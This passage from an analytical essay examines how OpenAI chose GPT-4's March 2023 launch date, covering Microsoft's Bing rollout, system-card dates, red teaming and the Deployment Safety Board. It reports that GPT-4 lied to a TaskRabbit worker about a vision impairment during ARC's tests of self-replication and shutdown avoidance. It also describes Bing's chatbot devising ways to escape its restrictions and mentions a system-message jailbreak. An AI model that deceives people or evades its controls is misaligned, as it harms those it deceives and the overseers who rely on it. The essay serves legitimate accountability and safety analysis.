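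The companies also had to share scarce hardware. iPhone in Canada's *Microsoft to Unveil GPT-4 Tools for Office 365 This Week* relayed The Information's report that Microsoft had been rationing GPUs, the chips that run these models, among its own teams since late 2022 to keep enough for Bing and the new Office features. OpenAI would have found it hard to offer GPT-4 to all its paying subscribers on Microsoft's servers that week without Microsoft's cooperation.

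All this is good evidence that Microsoft helped plan the launch, but it does not show that Microsoft picked the day. The supposed motive, giving each company its own day of headlines, is a sensible guess. Separate days would also have suited OpenAI, which would not have wanted its most important model to appear as a component of Office.

It is much less likely that OpenAI launched on Tuesday in response to Google's news that morning, and no source reports that it did. Besides preparing a technical report and a livestream, OpenAI had arranged for several organisations already using GPT-4 to appear in the launch, including the language-learning app Duolingo, the payments company Stripe, the bank Morgan Stanley and the government of Iceland. They had needed time to build something with the model and agree to take part. OpenAI therefore could not have improvised the launch, though this does not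 show when or why it chose the date.

OpenAI could still have had everything ready for a launch later in the week and moved it forward after hearing what Google was about to announce. Google had briefed reporters in advance, so the news might have reached OpenAI. However, OpenAI would have had to tell Microsoft and all the launch customers about the change at very short notice, and nobody has described that happening.

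The idea that GPT-4 launched on 14 March because it was Pi Day is a pure guess. No statement from OpenAI or Microsoft connects the two, and even if Pi Day played a part, it could only have influenced the choice of day within a week already settled for other reasons.

Of these possibilities, a plan in which OpenAI launched early in the week and Microsoft followed on Thursday fits the evidence best. It explains Braun's remark, the executives in the video and Microsoft's prompt confirmation without assuming that anyone changed a date at the last minute. But the same evidence would also fit if OpenAI had chosen the week first, for its own reasons, and Microsoft had arranged its event around it.

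### GPT-4 inside Bing

When Microsoft presented the new Bing on 7 February, it said only that the chatbot combined its own Prometheus system with a "new, next-generation OpenAI large language model", according to Neowin (2023). The next day, Stratechery raised the question of whether this was the launch of GPT-4.

On 14 March Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president responsible for search, confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4. He wrote that anyone who had used the Bing preview in the past five weeks had already experienced "an early version" of the model. The preview began on 7 February, exactly five weeks earlier, so Bing must have used GPT-4 from its first day. Some of the people who heard Braun promise that Microsoft would "introduce" GPT-4 could therefore already have used it through Bing.

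Although the release was limited, more than a million people joined Bing's waitlist in the first week, and Microsoft accepted testers from over 169 countries. Within days, the chatbot had argued with users, come up with ways to escape its restrictions and urged a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. On 18 February, *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing have OpenAI and Microsoft* (Mollman, 2023) described both companies as racing to reassure the public.

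Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, reported that 71 per cent of the feedback on Bing's AI answers was positive. It also acknowledged that chats of 15 or more questions could go wrong, and suggested that the model could become confused about which question it was answering and sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations and the number of questions a user could ask each day.

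OpenAI warned Microsoft early in 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, the Wall Street Journal reported some months later. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* relayed the story, and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing* added that OpenAI had predicted the kind of strange replies users later received. According to Techzine, Microsoft employees questioned the warning because ChatGPT was already public. Techzine objected that Bing and ChatGPT used different models. The objection is fair, because OpenAI's experience with GPT-3.5 could not have shown how a newer and more capable model would behave in a two-hour conversation.

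### Whether OpenAI was holding GPT-4 back until it was safe

In January, Altman said GPT-4 would come out "when we are confident we can do it safely and responsibly". If he meant GPT-4 in any form, Microsoft's launch of Bing weeks later was hard to reconcile with that condition. The Journal's report suggests that OpenAI thought the model needed more training. OpenAI either could not stop Microsoft or decided not to. GPT-4 was therefore already reaching the public through Bing in the five weeks before 14 March, and OpenAI was at most holding back the version under its own name until it was ready.

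OpenAI may well have been doing that. Microsoft had customised an early version of the model for search and connected it to its own software, so Bing's failures were not necessarily those of the model OpenAI was preparing for ChatGPT. The reported warning also supports the readiness explanation, because it implies that OpenAI had a standard that the February model did not meet. The warning would be stronger evidence if it were public. The story came out after Bing's problems were well known, when people at OpenAI had an interest in being remembered as the cautious side.

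The weeks in Bing might also have been useful as testing. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI needed data back from Microsoft to improve its models, and Microsoft argued that it could not develop a product like Bing "solely in the lab". Hundreds of thousands of users will try things that a few dozen experts do not. If OpenAI used Bing's conversations in the last stage of post-training, it had a safety reason to wait until some time after 7 February to launch GPT-4 itself. No public source establishes that OpenAI used the conversations this way, or that it required any particular result from Bing before launching.

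But Bing also gave OpenAI reasons to stop waiting. Delay protected fewer people once Microsoft had released the model. It was also commercially awkward for OpenAI, because people could use GPT-4 for free in Bing while OpenAI's paying subscribers were still using GPT-3.5. OpenAI could have acted on these reasons in good faith. A team deciding whether GPT-4's remaining flaws were acceptable would have known that the public had already used a worse-behaved version.

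Competition with Google may have affected GPT-4's release before anyone fixed the March date. If The Verge's sources were right, Microsoft brought Bing's launch forward while Google was preparing its own news, so the public got GPT-4 two or three weeks sooner than planned. That is better evidence of rivalry than anything known about 14 March, but Microsoft chose the Bing date, reportedly against OpenAI's advice.

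## OpenAI's stated reasons and the dated record of GPT-4's testing

OpenAI has never said why it chose 14 March, but it has explained why it did not release GPT-4 sooner. It says it finished training the model in the summer of 2022 and then spent more than half a year making it safe. It also published a few dates from its testing, which can be used to partly check that account.

### What Altman said before the launch

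In a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, Altman said GPT-4 would come out once OpenAI was confident it could release it safely and responsibly. He declined to give a date and said OpenAI would generally release its technology more slowly than people wanted.

On 24 February, eighteen days before GPT-4 launched, OpenAI published Sam Altman's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Altman described artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He wrote that OpenAI was becoming more cautious about creating and deploying models as it got closer to building such systems, and that public standards for deciding when a model is safe to release were important.

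These remarks are some evidence of OpenAI's reasons because Altman made them before the launch, when the company could still have acted against them. But they committed OpenAI to very little, because the condition for release was its own confidence, which outsiders could not check. Altman could have given Loizos the same answer even if he already had a March date in mind and did not want to announce it.

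### What OpenAI said from launch day onward

OpenAI first stated the length of the wait on 14 March, when it wrote in its launch post that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from its adversarial testing and from ChatGPT. Willison copied the passage to his blog that day. On its product page for GPT-4, OpenAI (2023) described the same six months as time spent making the model "safer and more aligned". On 15 March, Fortune (2023) reported on the work under a heading about six months of fine-tuning for safety and ease of use.

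At the end of March, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Altman replied on 13 April, speaking by video link at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He agreed with parts of the letter and said that OpenAI had waited more than six months between finishing GPT-4's training and releasing it, and had used the time to study the model's safety and bring in outside testers. On 16 May he gave a similar account under oath to a US Senate subcommittee, listing evaluations, external red teaming and tests for dangerous capabilities. When the senators asked about a pause, he said that OpenAI had waited more than six months to deploy the model.

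Altman had an obvious reason to bring this up, because his critics wanted a six-month delay and he could reply that OpenAI had in a sense already taken one. But OpenAI had published the six-month figure two weeks before the letter attracted attention, so he did not invent it in response.

In the launch post, OpenAI said it had *spent* six months aligning the model, which describes work. In the Senate, Altman said it had *waited* more than six months, which suggests that the model was done and OpenAI was holding it back. Altman may not have meant anything by the difference, but it affects how to explain the launch date. If OpenAI was still building the product in February, the launch could simply have followed the end of the work. If the product was already finished, OpenAI must have had some reason to stop holding it back in March.

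OpenAI's statements from before and after the launch are also hard to connect. In January, Altman gave a condition for release without a date or duration. From March onward, OpenAI gave a duration but did not say when or how it had become confident enough to meet that condition.

### Six months or eight

OpenAI has published two figures for the length of the wait, in the same sentence of different editions of its *GPT-4 System Card*. People who quoted the sentence in the days after launch gave it as "eight months on safety research, risk assessment, and iteration", and LifeArchitect's quotation also has eight. A later edition has six months.

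In the later edition, OpenAI thanks an engineer, Shane Jones, for finding a flaw that involved DALL-E 3, an image generator it released in the autumn of 2023, so the current text dates from then or later. OpenAI may have changed the number well before that. It does not appear to have explained the change, but it did add a footnote to the same sentence saying that it had begun some safety work even earlier, "such as safety testing of earlier checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training).

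The dates fit the smaller figure better. OpenAI wrote in the system card that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 but did not name a day, so the wait until the launch on 14 March 2023 was between 195 and 225 days, or 6.4 to 7.4 months. OpenAI also wrote that it had been working on the model and its deployment plan since early August. If training also ended in early August, the wait was a little over seven months.

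Altman's "more than six months" is the most accurate of the three figures. The original figure of eight months puts the start of testing at 14 July 2022, when GPT-4 was still in pretraining. That is right only if OpenAI was including tests on unfinished checkpoints, or if somebody counted every calendar month from August to March. Six months is a slight understatement unless OpenAI was counting from mid-September, when the alignment work proper may have begun.

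The discrepancy looks more like carelessness than an attempt to mislead, because a company trying to exaggerate its caution would have kept the larger number, and OpenAI replaced it with one that matched its launch post. It does show that "six months" was never a precise measurement, so the figure is a poor basis for concluding that OpenAI had fixed the testing period in advance.

### Competition as a reason to wait

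The disputed sentence comes from a short part of the card on acceleration. OpenAI wrote there that it worried that "racing dynamics", in which developers hurry to keep up with one another, would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful AI sooner. It called these dangers acceleration risk and said this was "one of the reasons" it had spent six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

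In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI named competition as a reason to delay the launch, whereas in the competition explanation, rivals made it launch earlier. Both could be true, since a company that feared a race in October could feel by March that it was losing one. But anyone who cites the card as proof that OpenAI was thinking about its rivals has to accept that, according to the card, this concern led OpenAI to delay.

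It is not entirely clear how acceleration risk could justify six months of *safety research*. One possibility is that OpenAI wanted the delay itself, because the longer GPT-4 stayed private, the later other companies would see what was possible and try to match it. Another is that OpenAI wanted to set an example, so that rivals would feel obliged to test their own models as thoroughly. OpenAI did not say which it meant. Delaying the release to slow rivals would have been a real sacrifice, while setting an example would have taken little extra effort if the company intended to do the work anyway.

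OpenAI consulted expert forecasters, who predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months and publicising it more quietly would both reduce acceleration. It also studied how GPT-4 might affect international stability and concluded that the main effect would be to increase demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI then launched without the extra delay and did not explain why in the system card. It gave a partial reason for not launching more quietly, saying that recent releases had shown the limits of keeping quiet about a striking new capability that anyone could try. It was presumably referring to ChatGPT.

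Within days, some readers found it hard to reconcile OpenAI's stated fear of a race with its actions. Others guessed that OpenAI had decided another six months would bring little benefit after the months already spent. That guess is reasonable and may well be right, but OpenAI has not confirmed it.

Concern about acceleration risk can explain why OpenAI delayed GPT-4, but not why it stopped delaying in March 2023. The concern would have been just as good a reason to wait in April or June as it had been the previous autumn, and arguably a better one after ChatGPT had prompted Google and others to move faster. Something else must have outweighed it by March, possibly satisfaction with the model, the commitment to Microsoft, or a feeling that the race had started anyway and further restraint would achieve little.

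### The dates in the testing record

OpenAI gave several dates in the system card and technical report it published with GPT-4, mostly in passing. The dates of the exam snapshots, for instance, come from a note about which version of the model OpenAI used for each test. These incidental dates are more useful than the public statements because OpenAI had no particular reason to choose them for how they would look.

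| Date | Event | Days before launch |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes pretraining and starts recruiting outside testers | 195 to 225 |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT opens to the public | 104 |
| 16 December 2022 | Snapshot used for a biology olympiad exam | 88 |
| 7 February 2023 | Bing preview begins with an early version of GPT-4 | 35 |
| 23 February 2023 | Snapshot used for written exam answers, which OpenAI called "non-final" | 19 |
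| 1 March 2023 | Snapshot used for multiple-choice exam questions | 13 |
| 9 March 2023 | Braun tells Microsoft customers that GPT-4 is coming "next week" | 5 |
| 10 March 2023 | OpenAI's own staff run adversarial tests on the launch version | 4 |

OpenAI was therefore still producing new versions less than three weeks before the launch. It described the 23 February snapshot as non-final, so the released version was presumably newer. The 1 March snapshot may have been the final one or very close to it.

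The test on Friday 10 March is the entry most relevant to the choice of date. It is the only adversarial test of the launch version that the card dates, and GPT-4 came out the following Tuesday. Braun had named the launch week on Thursday, the day before the test. If he was passing on a real plan, OpenAI had chosen the week before its staff ran the test. A terrible result could still have stopped the launch, but it is very unlikely that OpenAI was waiting for this test when it picked the week.

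OpenAI added that it had tested "multiple similar versions" before that Friday, so its staff probably had a good idea of what they would find. Software companies often run a last check on a release candidate after they have booked the launch. This is sensible, but it means that the launch date was set before the final check.

### What the outside testers had access to

OpenAI gave no dates for when each outside expert started or finished, but it did describe the versions they used. The experts used GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but with few safety measures, and later some versions with safety measures still in development, which OpenAI called precursors to GPT-4-launch. Most experts had found the pretrained base model too awkward to use.

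This arrangement makes sense if the purpose of red teaming is to find problems early enough to fix them. The experts did find some problems. GPT-4-early would list ways to kill many people on a tiny budget and suggest where to buy an unlicensed gun, while the launch version refused both requests. But OpenAI did not say that the experts tested the model it released, and it said explicitly that one group had not.

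That group was the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire money and other resources, and avoid being shut down. Its researchers connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself. They set it tasks such as carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person or installing an open-source language model on a new server. In one test, the model persuaded a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating themselves.

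ARC could not fine-tune the model and had no access to the final version, GPT-4-launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the final version could handle longer texts and had sometimes solved problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. It also wrote that ARC would have to test and fine-tune the final version before anyone could make a "reliable judgement" about these risks.

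OpenAI took this risk seriously enough to bring in a specialist group, yet it launched GPT-4 before the test it considered necessary had taken place. The danger was probably small, because the versions ARC tried were not close to succeeding. But if readiness had been OpenAI's only concern, it could have given ARC the new snapshot for a few weeks and launched in April. It did not, either because the date was already fixed or because the remaining uncertainty did not worry it enough.

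### Held back, or still in training?

OpenAI's statements and dates allow two readings. The first is that GPT-4 was essentially finished in the autumn of 2022 and OpenAI held it back for safety. The second is that the product did not exist until the end of February or the start of March 2023, when OpenAI completed the model's ordinary post-training, and that OpenAI launched it soon afterwards.

The model's early capability supports the first reading. In the technical report, the pretrained model averaged 73.7 per cent on multiple-choice exams and the fully trained model averaged 74.0. The snapshot from 16 December scored at about the 99th percentile in a semi-final of the US biology olympiad. GPT-4-early could already follow instructions well enough for experts in law and chemistry to use it. OpenAI could have sold a rough version with warnings before Christmas, and it would have been the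 best language model anyone could buy, but the company released ChatGPT on GPT-3.5 instead.

Most of the dated evidence supports the second reading, including the late snapshots and some of the post-training data. To reduce GPT-4's tendency to make things up, OpenAI collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as untrue and used them in post-training, along with further human comparisons. ChatGPT was released only on 30 November, so at least some of the training that shaped the final model took place in the second half of the "six months".

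OpenAI also used methods that served both safety and product quality. The classifier rewarded GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing safe ones, and its written rubric separated refusals in the right style from evasive ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones that looked almost the same, to teach GPT-4 to tell them apart.

Half of this work is safety work in the everyday sense, since it stops the model from helping people hurt others, while the other half makes the model less annoying to customers. GPT-4-early hedged too much and refused innocent requests, which would have been a problem for any company selling subscriptions, whatever its views on AI risk. Reducing false answers serves both purposes, because a chatbot that invents facts is unsafe and hard to sell to businesses such as banks. Fortune's heading about "safety and ease-of-use"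 describes the period more fairly than Altman's later talk of waiting.

Besides the 82 per cent drop in responses to disallowed requests, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual answers. On a standard test of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, GPT-4 gave toxic replies 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5. Because these figures compare GPT-4 with an older and weaker model, some of the gain in accuracy may have come from pretraining and already been present in August.

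Comparing GPT-4 with its own earlier versions would help show what the waiting period contributed, but OpenAI published few such comparisons. It did report that its work on false answers had raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, from around 30 per cent in an earlier version to around 60 per cent, but it did not date the earlier version. If GPT-4 had already reached 60 per cent in December, this test result did not hold up the launch for the next three months. The readiness explanation is much more plausible if GPT-4 reached that score in late February.

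Six or seven months wasn't obviously an unusually long wait by the standards of the time. OpenAI wrote in November 2022 that the model behind ChatGPT belonged to a series that had finished training early that year, which implies a gap of at least eight months or so between training and release, although developers could use other models in the series much sooner. Anthropic kept Claude private for most of a year. But OpenAI has since tested some later models for much less time, which suggests that six months was a choice and not a technical minimum.

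On balance, the second reading is more accurate for February and March, though the first has some merit for the autumn. OpenAI could have released a cruder GPT-4 in 2022 and chose to keep improving it, partly for safety reasons. But there is no sign that a finished model sat unused while the company waited for the right moment. The version people used on 14 March was probably less than three weeks old.

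The short gap between the end of the work and the launch fits the readiness explanation, but it would also fit a deadline set in advance. Post-training has no natural end, so a team with a mid-March deadline would also have frozen its last snapshot around the beginning of the month. The dates can't distinguish the two explanations without a record of when OpenAI first wrote down a target date.

### Whether GPT-4 had to meet a standard

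OpenAI does not appear to have published any test score that GPT-4 had to reach before launch, and the system card does not describe one.

OpenAI could have set a target score for GPT-4. It had built automatic tests for categories such as hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and it used them to score successive versions of the model during training. It published results from these tests but did not say what score it had been aiming for or whether any version had failed.

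OpenAI described the decision to launch as a balance between reducing risk, allowing useful applications and "learning from deployment". Learning from deployment is a reason to release a model before every question has an answer, because some problems only show up once many people are using it. OpenAI had argued for years that gradual public release was safer than long development in private. That argument makes it harder to test the explanation that GPT-4 launched because it was ready, since a company that expects to learn from its mistakes after launch can call a model ready while knowing about quite serious flaws in it.

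OpenAI did know of some weaknesses. It published an attack that put the offending instructions in the system message, the hidden text a developer uses to set up a chatbot, and considered this one of the most effective ways to get around the model's rules. It had mostly designed and tested its safety measures in English and with the United States in mind, and it warned that they might work less well in other languages. It said the measures remained "limited" and "brittle in some cases". OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these weaknesses, but they also suggest that any private standard it had was fairly lenient.

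Nobody outside OpenAI could have insisted on a stricter standard for release. *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, compared OpenAI's precautions with a voluntary framework from the US government's standards agency. It noted that the leading laboratories were mostly free to decide for themselves whether a system was safe enough to release. OpenAI may still have had internal rules, and its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft was supposed to approve releases of this kind. The company published its first formal risk thresholds for deploying models, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's launch.

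Without a threshold, "ready" meant that the people in charge were willing to go ahead, and both the test results and a partner's presentation on Thursday could have influenced them. They might still sincerely tell a senator afterwards that they had based the decision on safety.

### Competition as a reason for secrecy

OpenAI mentioned competition in one other context at the launch, to explain why its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware and computing power used, the makeup of the training data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Many researchers were annoyed because OpenAI had begun as a non-profit that promised to share its work.

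Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, defended the decision in interviews that week. Fortune reported his view that limiting what developers revealed about how they made their models would be important for safety as the models became more capable and could easily do great harm. But he told The Verge that the field was competitive and that competition was, for now, a more pressing reason for secrecy than safety.

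Sutskever's remarks show that OpenAI's leaders were thinking about competitors when they prepared the release, and that they let competition override a long-standing habit of openness. They probably also considered rivals when they discussed the timing, but the remarks don't establish that rivals determined the launch date.

A company with a comfortable lead would keep secret how it built a model to protect that lead, and a company that feared being overtaken would do so to avoid helping its competitors. Either would have withheld the same details in June as in March. Secrecy might have made OpenAI more relaxed about when to launch, because it reduced how much others could learn from the release. It might also have removed a reason to hold the model back. OpenAI's decision about what to publish doesn't show which of these happened.

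Withholding the details of how GPT-4 was built also fits the fear of acceleration that OpenAI expressed in the system card. It slows down other developers, which would suit a company worried about a race as well as one trying to win it. OpenAI also withheld its account of the training method, which might have included a fuller timetable of GPT-4's last months.

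## Accounts from insiders, in the press and under oath

OpenAI's publications do not explain how the company chose GPT-4's launch date, but employees, directors and outside testers have since described parts of the period to reporters and in court. Their best-documented story about fear of a rival is about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about fifteen weeks before GPT-4.

### The rumour that hurried ChatGPT

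In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao reports that OpenAI heard a rumour in November 2022 that Anthropic was about to release a chatbot. OpenAI had intended to wait for GPT-4 before offering the public a chatbot, but its leaders decided to release ChatGPT within two weeks, using the older GPT-3.5. Hao says the rumour was false, and Anthropic did not open Claude more widely until March 2023.

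Hao drew on about 300 interviews and spoke to more than 90 current or former OpenAI staff. OpenAI refused to cooperate, so the book doesn't include the company's own account of the decision. People who talk to an author without their company's approval may well be its critics. But the story is specific, and many of the people she interviewed were in a position to know what happened.

Kevin Roose of the New York Times had reported part of this in February 2023, citing three unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI. He wrote that the company had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 together with a few chatbots, but that executives changed course in mid-November. Some of them worried that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also hoped that feedback on an older model would help them improve the new one. Roose and Hao may have shared sources, so their accounts may not be independent.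 But Roose published his before GPT-4 came out, when few people had a reason to revise the story of its launch date.

Remarks by two former OpenAI directors support the account of haste but not the rumour about Anthropic, which neither mentions. Toner said in a podcast interview, quoted by Fortune (2024), that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified in 2026 that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about not being told of the release, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). The directors' surprise fits a decision that OpenAI made and carried out in two weeks, although Altman would still have had time to email the board.

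### Whether the same fear set GPT-4's date

No comparable account of the 14 March launch appears to have come out. Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who wrote another book about Altman's OpenAI, *The Optimist* (2025), has reported in detail on quarrels over GPT-4's approval. The excerpt that drew the most attention covers Altman's removal in November 2023 rather than GPT-4's schedule. The claim that competition determined GPT-4's launch date because it determined ChatGPT's is therefore an inference.

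The inference seems reasonable, because the same people ran OpenAI in both months. By February they also had more to worry about, since Google had announced Bard and several products were running on Claude. Hao's story also weakens the objection that OpenAI couldn't have been responding to competition in March because it had no reliable knowledge of its rivals' dates. OpenAI had no such knowledge in November either, but it still acted on a false rumour.

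But in November OpenAI released an older model, and it kept working on GPT-4 for another three and a half months. If fear of Anthropic had been enough to make OpenAI release GPT-4, it would have done so then. Perhaps GPT-4 was too rough to release at that point, in which case its condition limited how far competition could move the launch date. ChatGPT's success then removed some of the pressure, because a company with 100 million users had much less to lose by being second for a few weeks than a company with no public chatbot.

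The timing of GPT-4's launch also doesn't look like OpenAI's quick reaction in November, when it released ChatGPT about two weeks after deciding to do so. GPT-4 came out 36 days after Google announced Bard on 6 February. The comparison is rough, because a free chat page needs much less preparation than GPT-4's launch did.

The plan that Roose reported is harder to reconcile with pre-emption, because the only earlier plan on record was for early 2023, so a mid-March launch was on time or slightly late. This doesn't settle the matter, because "early 2023" is vague, OpenAI may have had its rivals in mind when it made the plan, and software projects often slip. Without pressure from Google, OpenAI might have let GPT-4 slip to May. In that case, competition would have prevented a delay rather than brought the launch forward.

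The November rumour may even have delayed GPT-4, because OpenAI suddenly had to run one of the most popular services on the internet with staff and hardware it could have used for the new model. But corrections from ChatGPT's users went into GPT-4's post-training and may have saved time. No insider seems to have said which effect was larger.

The lack of an insider story about March is only weak evidence that there is nothing to tell, because such stories can take years to appear. Hao's account of the Anthropic rumour came out two and a half years after the event.

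### What one early tester saw

While OpenAI's leaders were deciding what to do about ChatGPT, outsiders were already using GPT-4. One was Nathan Labenz, whose company Waymark was an OpenAI customer. He described his experience in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution released on 22 November 2023, days after the board removed Altman. He recalled that OpenAI emailed him access to the model in August 2022, when Waymark was about to feature on OpenAI's website as an early adopter. OpenAI was thus showing GPT-4 to at least one business customer in the month pretraining ended, at the start of what it later described as its safety period.

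Labenz joined the red team. The model he tested at first would do anything he asked, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. Later he saw a version that OpenAI presented as the safe one and found it almost the same. Alarmed, he contacted a member of OpenAI's board and urged the directors to try GPT-4 themselves. He told the story a year later in an episode that 80,000 Hours rebroadcast. In its introduction, 80,000 Hours noted that he thought the story might help explain what people at OpenAI had been thinking.

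Labenz's description of the first model matches what OpenAI published about GPT-4-early. He and OpenAI differ on how much progress the company had made by the time he saw the supposedly safe version. OpenAI described the work as continuing from August 2022 onward, and Labenz saw one stage of it. An outside tester generally cannot tell whether a weak safeguard is the company's best effort or an early attempt unless someone at the company explains the plan.

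Labenz feared throughout 2022 that OpenAI and Altman did not understand how powerful their system was, but he has said the company has repeatedly impressed him since.

His account gives some support to the idea that readiness determined the season of the launch. If the safe version was still that weak in the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had a serious reason not to release GPT-4 before Christmas, and the months of extra work were more than a formality. His account doesn't show whether that work was finished by March. He is also one person out of more than 50, and he spoke up during a crisis at the company, when a story about worried testers and an uninformed board was bound to attract attention.

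### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), OpenAI's joint review body with Microsoft, was meant to catch the problems that testers like Labenz found. It was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, which included Toner and Zilis and could hire and fire the chief executive. If the DSB had real authority, GPT-4 could not have launched until the DSB consented.

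It is hard to judge how strict the DSB was. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, Toner told the court in 2026 that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test for safety. She also said the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the methods improved with practice, they were presumably loosest early on, when the DSB was dealing with GPT-4.

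The best-known failure of the system happened in India in 2022, when Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the DSB had approved it. Users did not know which model they were talking to. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal memos. Farrow and Marantz report that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway.

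Microsoft at first denied that the test had taken place. It reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee went public, as the US legislators Warren and Trahan recounted in a letter to Altman. The test is one of the better-established facts in the dispute because Microsoft, which had the most reason to contest it, conceded it.

Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about the test. One of the independent directors learned of it from an employee after a board meeting Altman had attended, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Windows Central.

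According to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, told the court that the model did not present a huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents" while the technology was still relatively weak. She worried that a company that lets a partner skip the review of a fairly harmless model will find it harder to insist on the review of a dangerous one.

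Writers disagree about who was at fault. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI #12* that Altman "allowed" Microsoft to run the test, but according to the New Yorker, Microsoft overrode OpenAI's advice. Both could be accurate if OpenAI objected and then did nothing more. The New Yorker's account closely resembles the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI warned Microsoft in early 2023 against rushing GPT-4 into Bing. The two may describe separate episodes or one long argument.

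Microsoft openly favoured testing on the public. Mehdi said so to Axios in February 2023, and *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes his remark. Because its partner held this view, OpenAI could not rely on the DSB alone to keep GPT-4 private until it was satisfied.

Under oath in 2026, Altman described a partnership in which OpenAI kept more control. Asked about rights to AGI, he said Microsoft could commercialise OpenAI's technology only to the extent that OpenAI did so itself or with other partners, and that if OpenAI withheld research for safety reasons, it would withhold it from Microsoft too. That may correctly describe the contract as it stood by then, but in 2022 and early 2023 people were using GPT-4 through Bing before OpenAI had sold it to any subscriber.

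### What Altman told the directors about approvals

When OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023, they said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Four episodes involving product releases have since become public, mostly through Hagey's reporting and the 2026 trial.

| Episode | When | The allegation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Altman did not tell the directors before the release |
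| Bing test in India | 2022 | Microsoft used GPT-4 without the DSB's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors |
| Three additions to GPT-4 | Winter of 2022 | Altman said the DSB had approved all three, but it had approved only one |
| GPT-4 Turbo, a later version | 2023, after GPT-4's launch | Altman said OpenAI's lawyers had cleared it to skip the DSB, which the head lawyer denied |

The dispute over the three additions bears most directly on GPT-4's schedule. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt, calls them "somewhat controversial" enhancements and places Altman's statement in the winter of 2022. Pretraining ended in August of that year, so this most likely means the winter that began in December. The DSB was therefore reviewing parts of GPT-4 in the last few months before launch. Toner found out that the DSB had approved only one of the three additions.

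This is the best evidence that the DSB did not automatically approve whatever came before it. It had either rejected two of the additions or not yet decided on them. The summaries of Hagey's account do not identify any of the additions, so it would be a guess to say that one was the ability to read images, which OpenAI held back at launch.

The explanation for the launch date depends heavily on what happened to the other two features. If OpenAI postponed the launch until the DSB was satisfied, safety review helped set the date. If OpenAI dropped the unapproved features to keep to March, the date took priority, although the review still affected what the public received. OpenAI might also have launched with all three features without full approval.

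The story about GPT-4 Turbo is better supported because it includes sworn testimony. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to bypass the DSB. Asked whether she thought he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Even thezvi, who believes Altman deserved to lose his job, thought skipping the review was "not crazy" in itself and objected to the lie about the lawyers.

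These episodes suggest that OpenAI did review safety, but that executives and partners could bypass the review. They explain little about the launch date. Microsoft's unapproved test did not oblige OpenAI to launch in March, and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo came months too late to affect the decision. A company with a weak review process can still launch late because its product isn't good enough, and one with a strict process can set a date to beat a competitor and finish its reviews in time. No public account gives the date on which the DSB approved GPT-4 for general release. Approval in early February would suggest that something other than safety review delayed the launch, while approval on 13 March would suggest that the review was either the last step holding up the launch or a formality.

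The directors probably did not choose the date. They knew about GPT-4 and were asking about its approvals, but they depended on Altman for the answers. Tasha McCauley, another director, told the court that the board did not have much confidence in the information it was getting. Altman presented the same board as a safeguard in *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate* in May 2023, telling senators that the non-profit fully controlled the business and that every director had a duty to pursue safe and broadly beneficial AGI. That was true of the company's legal structure, but the board learned of one release from Twitter and of a test from an employee, so it was in no position to decide when products should come out.

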